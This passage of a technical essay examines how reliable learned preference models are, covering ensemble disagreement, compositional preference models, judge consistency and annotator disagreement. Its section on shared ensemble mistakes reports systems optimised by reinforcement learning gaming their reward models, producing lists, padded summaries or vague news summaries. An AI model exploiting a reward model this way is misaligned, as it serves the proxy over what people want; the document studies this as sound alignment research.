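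A bigger doubt is that much of the measured disagreement may be left over from the heads' random initialisation. Fitting a linear head to a frozen network is a logistic regression, like fitting the weights of a CPM, so with enough training all ten heads should end up nearly the same. But Banerjee and colleagues trained them for only half a pass through the data, with a learning rate that started at 10⁻⁵. Their optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than the learning rate at each step, so over 2,060 steps a weight could move by about 0.01. Random initial weights in a layer of this size are usually about that large. If the disagreement does come mostly from initialisation, a developer could learn very little from it about what the comparisons left uncertain.

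### Using the variance during optimisation

Banerjee and colleagues nevertheless found the variance useful. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, they multiply the penalty for moving away from the original system by the variance of each response's score. The system can then move freely towards responses on which the heads agree, but incurs a larger penalty for moving towards the others.

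They trained 80 GPT-2 systems with this method and 80 with the ordinary penalty, then scored all of them with a larger reward model. The average scores were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.34 against 0.31. But the method reduced the variance between systems from 0.076 to 0.012, and the share that did worse than the original system from 29% to 5%.

Part of this effect could come from a stronger average penalty. The variances of the raw scores average more than 4 on RewardBench, so unless the penalties are rescaled to the same average strength, the new method also holds the system much closer to its starting point. A comparison with a constant penalty of the same average strength would test this. The paper's other experiments replace the ensemble with language models that give a range of scores for each text, so they don't test disagreement between trained preference models.

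The method in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* changes the reward itself. It replaces the score R with

S = (R − c) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the response's score and c is an average score that gives more weight to scores with low variance. Suppose three responses have scores of 3, 2.5 and 1, with variances of 4, 0.25 and 1. Their adjusted scores are 0.19, 1.05 and −1.24, so the response with the reliable 2.5 overtakes the one with the doubtful 3.

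Banerjee and colleagues tested this with a new ensemble of 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this time fine-tuning the whole network on about 9,200 human comparisons. The heads averaged only 58.6% accuracy on 485 held-out pairs, so the experiment is a fair test of what a developer can do with a weak preference model.

They then used reinforcement learning to optimise two systems, and measured how often the result was worse than the original according to a separate reward model. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the adjusted score reduced this risk from 27.7% to 7.0% with the tightest limit on how far the system could move from the original, and from 64.3% to 4.7% with the loosest. For the smaller Pythia model, the risk fell from 15.5% to 14.8% with the tightest limit and from 37.8% to 24.7% with the loosest. This measure counts a tiny improvement the same as a large one,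 so it shows that the method is safer but not how much the systems improved.

A variance penalty with λ = 0.1 barely helped in the same experiment. This doesn't necessarily contradict Coste and colleagues, who subtracted the penalty from the ensemble mean. Banerjee and colleagues subtracted it from a single head's score and used the other 19 heads only to estimate the variance, so their version lost the benefit of averaging. The plain mean of all 20 heads, which takes no more compute, would have been a stronger baseline.

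The number of members matters too. In a simulation with known true rewards, Banerjee and colleagues found that ignoring variance led to a 3.4% risk of ending up worse than the starting point. Estimating the variance from five simulated members reduced the risk to 2.3%, and using 20 members reduced it to 1.0%. With three members, the risk rose to 5.2% because the variance estimates were too noisy to be useful.

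### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Disagreement could also help a project decide which pairs to pay people to label. If the models already agree that one response is better, another human judgement will usually improve them little, so it seems sensible to label the pairs on which they disagree. This is a form of active learning, in which the learning method selects its own training examples. Gleave and Irving note that an ensemble method of this kind had helped in about three quarters of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in an earlier study.

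Gleave and Irving tested methods for choosing which pairs to label, using the human comparisons from *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They repeatedly drew 16 pairs of summaries at random, used a method to choose one pair, and revealed its human label. One method chose the pair on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. Another chose the pair for which a model's prediction was closest to 50%. A third picked a member of the ensemble at random and chose the pair it scored highest. None did significantly better than random choice, with either 1,024 or 4,096 labels.

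A prediction near 50% is a poor guide to which comparisons to label because it has two possible causes. The model may have had too little relevant training data, in which case a label helps, or people may be divided, in which case one more label is nearly random. Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is supposed to isolate the first cause.

To check whether an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn from this model, so they knew how wrong each prediction was. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement accounts for only about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the correlation is weak mainly because the members share the same pretrained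 network.

The experiment also limited how much any method could gain. Its active-learning model had 417 million parameters and reached only 61.8% accuracy even when trained on all 92,858 comparisons, so a better selection of 4,096 could have raised accuracy by only a few points. The methods also had to choose from existing pairs, whereas a project collecting its own data can generate new responses until its models clearly disagree.

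This result dates from 2022 and covers a single, fairly narrow task, so it is weak evidence about current models. It does show that developers shouldn't assume labels chosen by disagreement are more useful than random ones. Eisenstein and colleagues have since released their 15 pretrained networks, so a project could repeat the test with an ensemble whose members each start from a different one.

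## Whether the features or the small number of fitted weights produce agreement

Two CPMs fitted to separate samples gave nearly the same scores, whereas fine-tuned preference models can disagree even when trained on identical comparisons. Go and colleagues give two reasons for the CPMs' agreement. In their introduction, they credit the features, which people chose to be meaningful and which should therefore make the model less likely to learn accidental patterns. When they discuss the agreement test, they credit the small number of fitted weights.

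If meaningful features produce the agreement, a project should put its effort into choosing and wording them. If the small number of weights produces it, any 14 reasonably predictive numbers from a fixed language model would work equally well, and nobody would have to name them.

### Expected agreement for any number of weights

The earlier estimate for 14 weights extends to linear models of any size. Suppose that two models each have C weights, fitted to separate sets of n comparisons. Suppose also that the differences between the two responses are uncorrelated across features, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate then takes five steps:

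1. A comparison with outcome probability p adds p(1 − p) times the squared feature difference to the information about that feature's weight. For close calls p is near ½, so the average contribution is about ¼.
2. All n comparisons together supply n/4, and the variance of the fitted weight is the reciprocal, 4/n.
3. On a new pair, the errors in the C weights add a variance of about 4C/n to one response's predicted lead over the other.
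4. The correct weights alone would give this lead a variance of s², where s² is the sum of their squares.
5. The two models share the correct part and have independent errors, so the correlation between their predicted leads is

s² / (s² + 4C/n).

If the leads are normally distributed, the two models order a share 1 − arccos(correlation)/π of all pairs the same way.

The quantity s measures how strongly the features predict preferences. With s = 1, a model with perfect weights would match about 67% of the labels, which is close to the accuracy of real CPMs. With s = 0.5, it would match about 60%. The earlier estimate for the published GPT-3.5 weights corresponds to C = 14 and s ≈ 0.67.

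The table gives the correlation and, in brackets, the share of pairs ordered the same way. A dash marks cases with fewer than five comparisons per weight, where the approximation is too poor to use.

| Weights | s | 100 comparisons | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.64 (72%) | 0.90 (86%) | 0.95 (90%) | 0.99 (97%) |
| 14 | 0.5 | 0.31 (60%) | 0.69 (74%) | 0.82 (80%) | 0.98 (93%) |
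| 100 | 1 | – | 0.56 (69%) | 0.71 (75%) | 0.96 (91%) |
| 1,000 | 1 | – | – | – | 0.71 (75%) |

The formula doesn't depend on whether the features have names or make sense to a person, so 14 meaningless numbers that predicted preferences equally well would give the same agreement. However, a model with 1,000 weights would need about 36,000 comparisons to agree with its twin as closely as a 14-weight model does with 500.

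Better features still help, because they increase s. Halving s reduces agreement as much as quadrupling the number of weights does. Two models fitted to a short list of bad features would therefore agree poorly, since their scores would be mostly noise.

The approximation fails completely when there are nearly as many weights as comparisons. A logistic regression can then usually fit every training label, and its weights grow without limit unless they are penalized.

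With a penalty, the number of weights can be a poor guide to the error. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) analyses a linear score on top of a fixed set of features, such as the output of a language model with its last layer removed. In general, the squared error in the predicted leads is proportional to C/n, as in the formula above. If only k of the weights are nonzero, the best achievable error is proportional to (k/n) log(C/k).

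If only 14 of 4,096 features matter, k log(C/k) is about 80. A suitable method could therefore learn the large model about as easily as one with 80 weights, up to constant factors. Yao and colleagues prove that a penalty which sets many weights to exactly zero comes close to this rate under some further conditions. But a language model usually spreads a property such as factuality over many of its internal numbers, so more than 14 of them may matter.

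None of this covers fine-tuned networks. Applied to them, the formula predicts almost no correlation between two 3-billion-parameter models for any affordable number of comparisons. Yet the largest models of Eisenstein and colleagues were right on about 70% of held-out pairs, which would be impossible if their scores were almost entirely noise. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and usually changes them only a little, so the comparisons have far less to determine than the parameter count suggests.

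### Fewer features, new wording and smaller extractors

Go and colleagues varied the number of features in the Flan-T5 version of their model. They put helpfulness first, ordered the others by importance, and kept only the first k features. The table shows how often the model's best-of-16 choice beat a random response.

| Features | Win rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (helpfulness) | 0.707 | 0.030 |
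| 3 | 0.715 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 0.754 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.735 | 0.037 |
| 14 | 0.742 | 0.034 |

The differences are too small to show that 14 features are better than one, or that six are better than 14. The standard preference model's win rate was 0.588, so using the helpfulness score alone gave about three quarters of the full CPM's improvement over the standard model.

That result needs no human comparisons. With a single feature, the fitted weight only rescales the scores, which doesn't change any ranking unless the weight is negative. Two models with positive weights therefore agree perfectly whatever samples they learn from, if they break ties the same way. Ties should be common, because the extractor gives whole numbers from 1 to 10.

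Most of the CPM's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from information about good answers already encoded in the extractor. The evaluation may exaggerate this advantage because its prompt has Claude rate helpfulness first. The fitted weights don't show how well the helpfulness score works alone, since its weight in the full Flan-T5 model is only 0.037.

Paraphrasing the features left the win rate almost unchanged, which supports the same conclusion. Some paraphrases changed more than the wording. For example, the original prompt asked whether a reply "is biased or one-sided", while the paraphrase asked whether it was objective. However, two versions of a model can have the same win rate and choose different responses, and the paper doesn't report how often these two versions chose the same one.

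A larger extractor had a clearer effect. It raised the win rate and moved the CPM's scores closer to those of a preference model trained on much more data. The number of features stayed the same, so a small number of weights can't explain the improvement. Go and colleagues measured agreement between CPMs only with their two main extractors, so we don't know whether two CPMs also agree more closely with a larger extractor, as the formula predicts if s increases.

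Earlier results are mixed. Named directions outperformed random ones in the experiments of Wojtowicz and colleagues, which suggests that the features produce agreement. But the gap between five-feature CPMs in *Dataset Featurization* was small, which suggests that agreement comes from the small number of weights.

### Small models without named features

Go and colleagues did not include a control that fits a small, penalised model to a language model's embeddings instead of named features. This control could use the same logistic regression as a CPM, with only the inputs changed.

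Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) come close to this control in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, but they use more flexible models. They convert each response into 2,048 numbers using Gemma-2B, a small open language model, with its weights fixed. They then train either a three-layer neural network or LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model. They repeat each experiment with five random seeds and judge the results by the gold score of the best of 500 responses.

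In Sun, Shen and Ton's experiments, performance depended on the training objective as well as the number of labels. A simple classifier, trained to recognise winning and losing responses separately, generally did better than the Bradley-Terry model and improved more steadily with extra data. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human labels are usually much noisier than that, so the training objective could matter to a small project too.

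Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, extend the approach down to 500 comparisons and add fine-tuned preference models as a baseline. Their small network has fewer than 600,000 weights. They compare it and LightGBM with fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Gemma-2B, using 500 to 10,000 comparisons and label error rates from about 5% to 45%. The results depended on the amount and quality of the data:

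- With few comparisons, the models on frozen embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned ones or better.
- With very noisy labels, they again matched or beat the fine-tuned models.
- With more and cleaner data, fine-tuned Gemma-2B pulled ahead on helpfulness, while the embedding models kept up on harmlessness.

*Reusing Embeddings* also reports much lower variance for the models on frozen embeddings. This is evidence against the idea that stability requires named features, because nobody chose or named the 2,048 inputs. It also weakens the idea that stability comes from having few fitted weights. A network with several hundred thousand weights, far more than 500 comparisons can determine, was still more stable than the fine-tuned models.

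Freezing the language model may therefore explain much of the agreement. Training then can't change how the model represents a response, so a small sample can only change how the score uses that representation. CPMs also leave the language model unchanged. Their short list of features may reduce the remaining variation without being the main reason for the agreement.

That conclusion is tentative because the lower variance is in the models' measured performance. *Reusing Embeddings* doesn't report how often two models trained on separate samples chose the same response. There is also some evidence that the embedding models still disagreed, since averaging ten of them improved the results, which couldn't happen if all ten gave the same scores. The benefit of averaging shrank when only 5% of the labels were wrong, so noisy labels probably caused some of the differences.

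Two other papers offer evidence that simple models can be accurate, but they don't settle the question of agreement. In *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a linear reward model was right on 66% of test comparisons from Bai and colleagues' dataset, compared with 62% for a fully fine-tuned GPT-2. GPT-2 is a weak baseline by current standards, so this doesn't show that linear models can compete with a well-trained modern preference model.

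*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a linear layer on a frozen model of images and text can also make a strong preference model. But the training comparisons determined which signals that layer used, and models with similar benchmark scores could have different strengths. Two models that share a frozen representation can therefore learn different things, at least when their comparisons come from different sources, and they can differ in more ways than two models that share a short list of named features.

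### Variation from the extractor

Disagreement between CPMs can come from the extractor, the language model that scores the features, as well as from the fitted weights. Go and colleagues always used the extractor's most likely answer, and both CPMs in each pair used the same extractor and prompts. Their agreement test therefore couldn't detect disagreement caused by random scoring, a different prompt or a new version of the extractor.

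More comparisons can't remove variation caused by noise in the feature extractor. Suppose a fifth of the variance in every feature score is random noise, independent between features and between runs. If the features are uncorrelated, two CPMs with identical weights would have scores that correlate at only 0.8, and they would order about 80% of pairs the same way.

The amount of random noise depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses its words. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which language-model judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores was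 typically 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

In that experiment, the judge's average scores still ranked the responses equally well at all three temperatures, correlating at about 0.88 with their intended levels. This is less reassuring for best-of-n selection, because the responses came from three widely separated levels, whereas the best few of 256 candidates may be almost equally good. Small random errors can then change which candidate the model keeps.

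Repeatability also depends on what the judge has to assess. For *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in list form, researchers ran one judge five times at temperature 0.7. The judge gave between 86% and 90% of the answers the same score every time, and the average scores hardly changed. Judges were less consistent on open-ended conversations. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench, a chatbot test.

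When judging summaries, Qwen 3 was highly consistent on coherence but not on fluency. A CPM's features could differ in the same way. For example, its factuality scores could be steady while its readability scores are noisy. A developer can check this by scoring the same few hundred responses twice before collecting any comparisons.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove every inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured how unstable their judgements were within pairs. The smaller model's instability stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 on the harder questions. Random word choice was evidently not the main cause, so a temperature of 0 would probably leave most of that instability.

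Changing the version of the extractor can have larger effects. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models mark 2,377 school essays in Portuguese and English, with an analysis plan fixed before data collection. All five model version changes in the study altered how severely the judge marked, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. One model also became unavailable during the study, which is a practical risk of relying on a hosted extractor.

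A uniform change in severity would do little harm to a CPM. If a new version gives every response two points less for factuality, the difference between any two responses' scores stays the same. The change becomes a problem when a project mixes scores from both versions. But the changes in Sunkavalli's study went beyond severity, since agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases. After such an update, a project should refit its weights and check whether the new model still chooses the same responses.

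In the same study, rewording the marking instructions largely preserved the order of the judges from most lenient to most severe in Portuguese, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the correlation in English was only 0.56. These figures concern severity rather than the ranking of essays, so they don't contradict the stable win rate that Go and colleagues found. But they show that the effect of new wording can differ from one language model to another, which is a reason for caution because Go and colleagues tested one set of paraphrases with one extractor.

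Their decision to score each feature in a separate prompt therefore looks sensible. When a judge scores several qualities at once, its general impression tends to influence every score, which educational researchers call a halo effect. Separate prompts halved this effect in Sunkavalli's test. Feature scores overlap less when the halo effect is smaller, which should make the fitted weights more stable and easier to interpret.

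### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A researcher could separate these explanations by training several kinds of model on the same samples of comparisons:

- a CPM with 14 named features;
- a logistic regression on 14 unnamed directions in the extractor's own embeddings;
- a penalised logistic regression on the whole embedding;
- a fine-tuned version of the same language model, with its training settings chosen separately for each dataset size.

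Go and colleagues took 20,000 comparisons from each dataset, which would be enough to train 20 independent pairs of models with 500 comparisons per model. For each pair, the researcher would measure each model's accuracy, how often the two models order a pair of responses the same way, and how often they choose the same response out of 16.

If CPMs agree because they have few weights, models fitted to the 14 unnamed directions should agree as well as CPMs fitted to the 14 named features, after adjusting for accuracy, since less predictive features reduce agreement by themselves. If freezing the language model is enough to produce agreement, the regression on the whole embedding should agree with its twin nearly as well as a CPM does with its own, despite having thousands of weights. Named features would improve agreement further only if CPMs agreed better than equally accurate models with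 the same number of unnamed inputs.

The models on embeddings would train quickly. *Reusing Embeddings* reports that training on 10,000 comparisons took 8 seconds for LightGBM and 28 seconds for the small neural network, both without a graphics processor, while Gemma-2B took 79 minutes with one. Scoring the named features would take more computation. Scoring both responses in all 20,000 comparisons on 13 prompted features would require 520,000 prompts, but the researcher could reuse the scores for every model.

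The researcher could use the same scores to test the extractor. They could fit two CPMs to the same 500 comparisons, using different extractors or differently worded features, and compare their disagreement with that of two CPMs fitted to different samples. If changing the extractor caused more disagreement than changing the sample, collecting another 500 comparisons would do little to make the scores consistent.

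## Whether agreement shows that a model is right

If people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs, a preference model that scores every response by its word count is 60% accurate, and copies of it agree with each other on 100% of pairs. Two better models, each 70% accurate, would agree on only 58% of pairs if their errors were independent. A developer who chose the method with the higher agreement would therefore choose the less accurate one.

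### What two runs can reveal

One can split the score that run i gives a response into three parts:

score = q + c + uᵢ,

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that every run makes, and uᵢ is run i's own error, which averages zero over many runs and has variance v. Subtracting one run's score from another's cancels both q and c and leaves u₁ − u₂. For independent runs, the expected square of this difference is 2v, while the expected squared error of a single run is c² + v. Half the squared difference between two runs therefore estimates v and contains no trace of c. If c is 2 and v is 0.01, two runs typically differ by about 0.14 while both are wrong by about 2.

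Training more copies doesn't remove the shared error c, because the average of J runs still has an expected squared error of c² + v/J. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no analysis of the scores alone can recover the shared error. If a response were really one point better and every model's error on it were one point lower, the scores would be the same, so nobody can tell from the scores which case is true. Telling them apart requires outside information, such as human judgements or answers that someone can check.

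When runs start from the same pretrained network, that network's mistakes are part of c, the error the runs share. Using different networks moves some of those mistakes into u, the error that differs between runs, where comparing the runs can detect them.

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) shows that the expected disagreement between training runs of a classifier equals their error on new data if the runs are jointly calibrated. The runs used stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, and in practice a single pair was often enough to predict the error. For preference models, calibration would mean that when 70% of runs favour a response, people favour it 70% of the time. Two random runs would then disagree on 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of such pairs, and a random run would also disagree with a random person on 42% of them.

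But calibration depends on how the runs relate to people's choices, so a developer needs labels to check it. The word counter is badly calibrated because its copies always agree but are right only 60% of the time. The largest preference models of Eisenstein and colleagues are less badly calibrated. They disagreed on 14% to 22% of pairs of summaries, but their average error on human comparisons was 28.6%. The gap is only a rough sign of shared mistakes, because the pairs behind the two figures came from different sources and some of the error is noise in the labels.

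### How much error models share

Research suggests that language models used as judges often make the same errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten judges with that correlation provide only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, by the formula J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies.

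Other studies also found that better models share more errors. Questions with several wrong answers are the most informative test, because two models can both be wrong and still give different answers. On one such set of questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. On another set, the figure was 60%. More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy.

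This affects the advice to test a CPM by changing its extractor. If two extractors give different scores, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when their scores match. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), specialised decision models and ordinary language models judged the same texts by written criteria. The two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. The study couldn't determine why. The human raters may have followed unwritten conventions, in which case better judges wouldn't solve the problem.

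*Wrong Together* (2026) comes closest to measuring c directly. It tested language models that simulate users in different countries and found that 58% of the variance in their errors was common to all of them. Disagreement between simulators would therefore reflect only the other 42%. Much of the shared error was also the same in every country, so it could be corrected. Estimating each question's bias in seven countries and subtracting it in others reduced the average error from 0.194 to 0.129, while subtracting a bias estimated from unrelated questions raised it to 0.246. A modest amount of outside data can therefore reduce errors that adding more simulators would not reveal.

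Standard preference models share some errors and differ in others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on questions with known answers. All five had a length bias, but an older model favoured long answers while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove the old bias from the training data. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same wrong answer prefaced with doubt. When the correct answer was the hedged one, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An ensemble of these five models would give some warning of the length bias, because the models disagree about length, but no warning of the preference for confident mistakes, because they all share it.

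### CPMs against an outside standard

This doesn't mean that consistent models are usually wrong. If two methods have the same shared error, the more consistent one is more accurate. Go and colleagues also found some evidence that their CPMs were better as well as more consistent.

The researchers used two reference models, both fine-tuned versions of the language model DeBERTa. Each was trained on a large collection of data, one including HH-RLHF and the other including SHP. When the researchers used a reference model to select the best of n responses, the CPMs' scores for those responses stayed closer to the reference model's scores than the standard model's did. They then used the reference models as gold models to label training data for new preference models, and used each new model for best-of-n selection. The table shows the rank correlation between the new models' scores and the gold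 scores as n increased.

| Learned model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| CPM with GPT-3.5 as extractor | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| CPM with Flan-T5 as extractor | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard model based on Flan-T5 | 0.665 | 0.057 |

To calculate these correlations, Go and colleagues averaged the selected responses' learned scores and gold scores separately for each n, then correlated the two lists of averages. The average learned score rises with n almost by construction, so the correlation mostly shows whether the average gold score rises steadily too. A correlation of 0.997 therefore doesn't mean that the CPM ranked individual responses almost exactly as the gold model did.

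The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the improvement. In an invented example, selection with one model gives average gold scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, while selection with another gives 0, 1, 2 and 1.9. The correlation is 1 for the first model and 0.8 for the second, although the second chose much better responses at every n above 1. The GPT-3.5 version had a further advantage because the researchers tested it only up to n = 16, which left less room for its gold score to start falling. The fair comparison is between the two models based on Flan-T5. In that comparison, the CPM's lead is large on both datasets, and the standard model's 0.057 on SHP means that stronger selection brought no steady improvement.

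The gold models also make errors. The gold model for HH-RLHF is the older model in the tests of Fein and colleagues, which favoured long answers. When it chose between correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems, it did no better than chance if the solutions were of similar length, but usually chose correctly if the correct one was more than twice as long. The 14 features of a CPM include length and sufficient detail, so a gold model that favours long answers should be unusually easy for a CPM to imitate. Human preferences may be harder to express in those features.

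A noisy standard can also make the models look wrong. If a reference model scores a response 1 too high, every preference model appears to score it 1 too low. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the models, while leaving their disagreement unchanged. Their remedy is to calculate each model's apparent error against two standards with unrelated errors, multiply the two results, and average the products over many responses, so that the noise cancels and the real error remains. This works best when the standards are of different kinds, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. Two people who label the same responses independently might also work, provided they don't share a bias.

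### When a flexible model overtakes a restricted one

Whatever a CPM's features miss remains in c, no matter how many comparisons the CPM learns from. Go and colleagues report results that may reflect this limit. On HH-RLHF, the reference model's best-of-16 choices beat random responses 82.9% of the time, compared with 74.2% for the CPM based on Flan-T5.

The hint is weak because the 8.7-point lead has a combined standard error of about 6, and on SHP the reference model led by only 3.9 points with an even larger error. The reference model also differed from the CPM in architecture and in the kind of data it learned from, so we can't attribute its lead to the amount of data alone. A better extractor can also raise the CPM's ceiling. With GPT-3.5 as the extractor, the CPM nearly matched the reference model on HH-RLHF and beat it on SHP, though in a single round of selection. The reference model's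 24-point lead over the standard model trained on 10,000 comparisons is much clearer. A fine-tuned model can evidently do well on this task, so the standard model's poor result doesn't reflect a limit of flexible models in general.

If a restricted model has less variance and a flexible one has less shared error, the better choice depends on the number of comparisons. We can compare them roughly using the earlier estimate for linear models, an error variance of about 4C/n for C weights and n comparisons. Suppose the true lead has variance 1, the restricted model has 14 weights and misses features that account for 0.2 of that variance, and the flexible model behaves as if it had 100 weights and misses nothing.

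| Comparisons | Restricted model, variance between runs | Restricted model, total error | Flexible model, variance between runs and total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 2,000 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

The flexible model becomes more accurate than the restricted model at about 1,700 comparisons. With 10,000, it has a fifth of the restricted model's error, yet two restricted models still agree far more than two flexible ones do. Restricted models agree more at every dataset size in the table, so a developer can't use agreement to decide when to switch to the flexible model.

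The crossing point depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the missing features account for 0.4 of the variance, it falls to about 860 comparisons. If they account for 0.2 again but the flexible model behaves as if it had 1,000 weights, it rises to nearly 20,000. Nobody knows these quantities in advance for a real preference model, so finding the crossing point requires experiments.

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have located the crossing point for language preference models. The experiments of Go and colleagues suggest that it lies above 10,000 comparisons for their Flan-T5 models on HH-RLHF, where the CPM still led by 15 points. On SHP, the two models were already about level at 10,000. *Reusing Embeddings* points to an earlier crossing when labels are clean. Its fine-tuned Gemma-2B overtook the models trained on frozen embeddings within the tested range of 500 to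 10,000 comparisons, at least on helpfulness. But the frozen-embedding models didn't use a short list of features.

The closest direct evidence comes from outside language models. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) compared small reward networks whose underlying representation either stayed frozen or changed during training. The two kinds did about equally well with 5 to 10 comparisons, and the unfrozen networks did better with more. However, the paper's own method, a linear reward on specially trained features, worked best with the representation frozen. Unfrozen networks started to do better at around ten comparisons, but that is weak evidence of where this point lies for a language model with billions of weights. The results show how much the effect of freezing can vary between settings.

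Developers can look for the amount of data at which a flexible model becomes more accurate than a restricted one by training both on growing subsets of their data and plotting accuracy on held-out comparisons. If the restricted model's accuracy has flattened while the flexible model's is still rising, the curves give a rough idea of how many more comparisons the flexible model would need to overtake it.

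### Mistakes that every model in an ensemble made

Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to optimise systems against single preference models and against the mean of five, and tracked how the outputs changed. They found several errors that persisted even in ensembles of models with different pretrained networks.

- **Replies to users** turned into lists. About half the replies ended up in a list format with the ensemble and with three of its five members. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of replies had this format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected ones.
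- **Summaries of Reddit posts** doubled in length with the ensemble. The longest stretch of text they had in common with the post doubled too. People had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries and for copied text.
- **Summaries of news articles** became shorter and contained fewer numbers. In this task, the reward models judged only whether a summary was consistent with the article, and a short, vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong.

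The first two tasks show that shared errors can have different sources. People's slight preference for length was in the training data, and optimisation exaggerated it. The preference for lists wasn't visible in the data, so the models must have picked it up indirectly, and most of them did so in the same way. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to give good warnings about examples near the boundary between good and bad, but too few about those far from the training data. Optimisation moves a system's outputs far from that data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

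The news summaries are the closest parallel to a CPM. Consistency with the article was in effect the only feature, and nothing rewarded a summary for being informative. All the models learned the same easy way to score well, and ensembles brought little improvement. A CPM with 14 features covers much more, but the same problem can arise with any quality its features omit. For example, if people value concrete examples and no feature measures them, the regression gives some of the credit to detail, because responses with examples tend to be more detailed. The model then predicts human choices reasonably well until optimisation produces detailed responses with no useful examples. A second CPM fitted to other comparisons will reward the same responses.

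People's choices can reveal the omission, though agreement between the two CPMs won't. A developer could select pairs of responses that the CPM scores nearly equally and ask several people to compare each pair. If most of them prefer the same response in a pair, they are responding to something that the features miss or the model weighs wrongly. It is best to include responses from an optimised system, because the missing quality may hardly vary in the original ones.

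### When people disagree with one another

So far, q has stood for a single true quality. But annotators often disagree, and the usual form of preference data can't show why. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for forced choices between two responses, where each label comes from an anonymous person who is asked only once.

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 50 choose each. Everyone may be unsure and might answer differently from one day to the next. Or people may have firm but opposite preferences, for example if half want a short answer and half want a thorough one. Or everyone may think the two are equally good, or impossible to compare, and pick one at random because the form requires a choice. The labels look the same in all three cases, and additional labels would still split evenly.

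Asking some people the same question twice and letting people decline to choose would separate the cases.

| Explanation | Two different people disagree | One person's two answers differ | People who decline if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone sees a tie | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Saravanan and colleagues express the general result with three quantities. The average direction μ runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for an even split. Persistent disagreement τ is the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. The last quantity, α, is the share of answers that would be neither A nor B if people were free to say so. Ordinary labels determine only μ. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

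α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

If 70% of people choose A, for example, μ is 0.4, but the share of hidden ties could be anything from 0 to 60%, and τ anything from 0 to 0.84. Asking each person the same question twice determines τ, because the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person's two answers differ, equals τ/2. For the two firm camps, the difference is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so τ is 1.

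Both rates must come from the same pairs. For example, taking the first rate from InstructGPT's labelers and the second from the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would give a negative τ, but τ cannot be negative.

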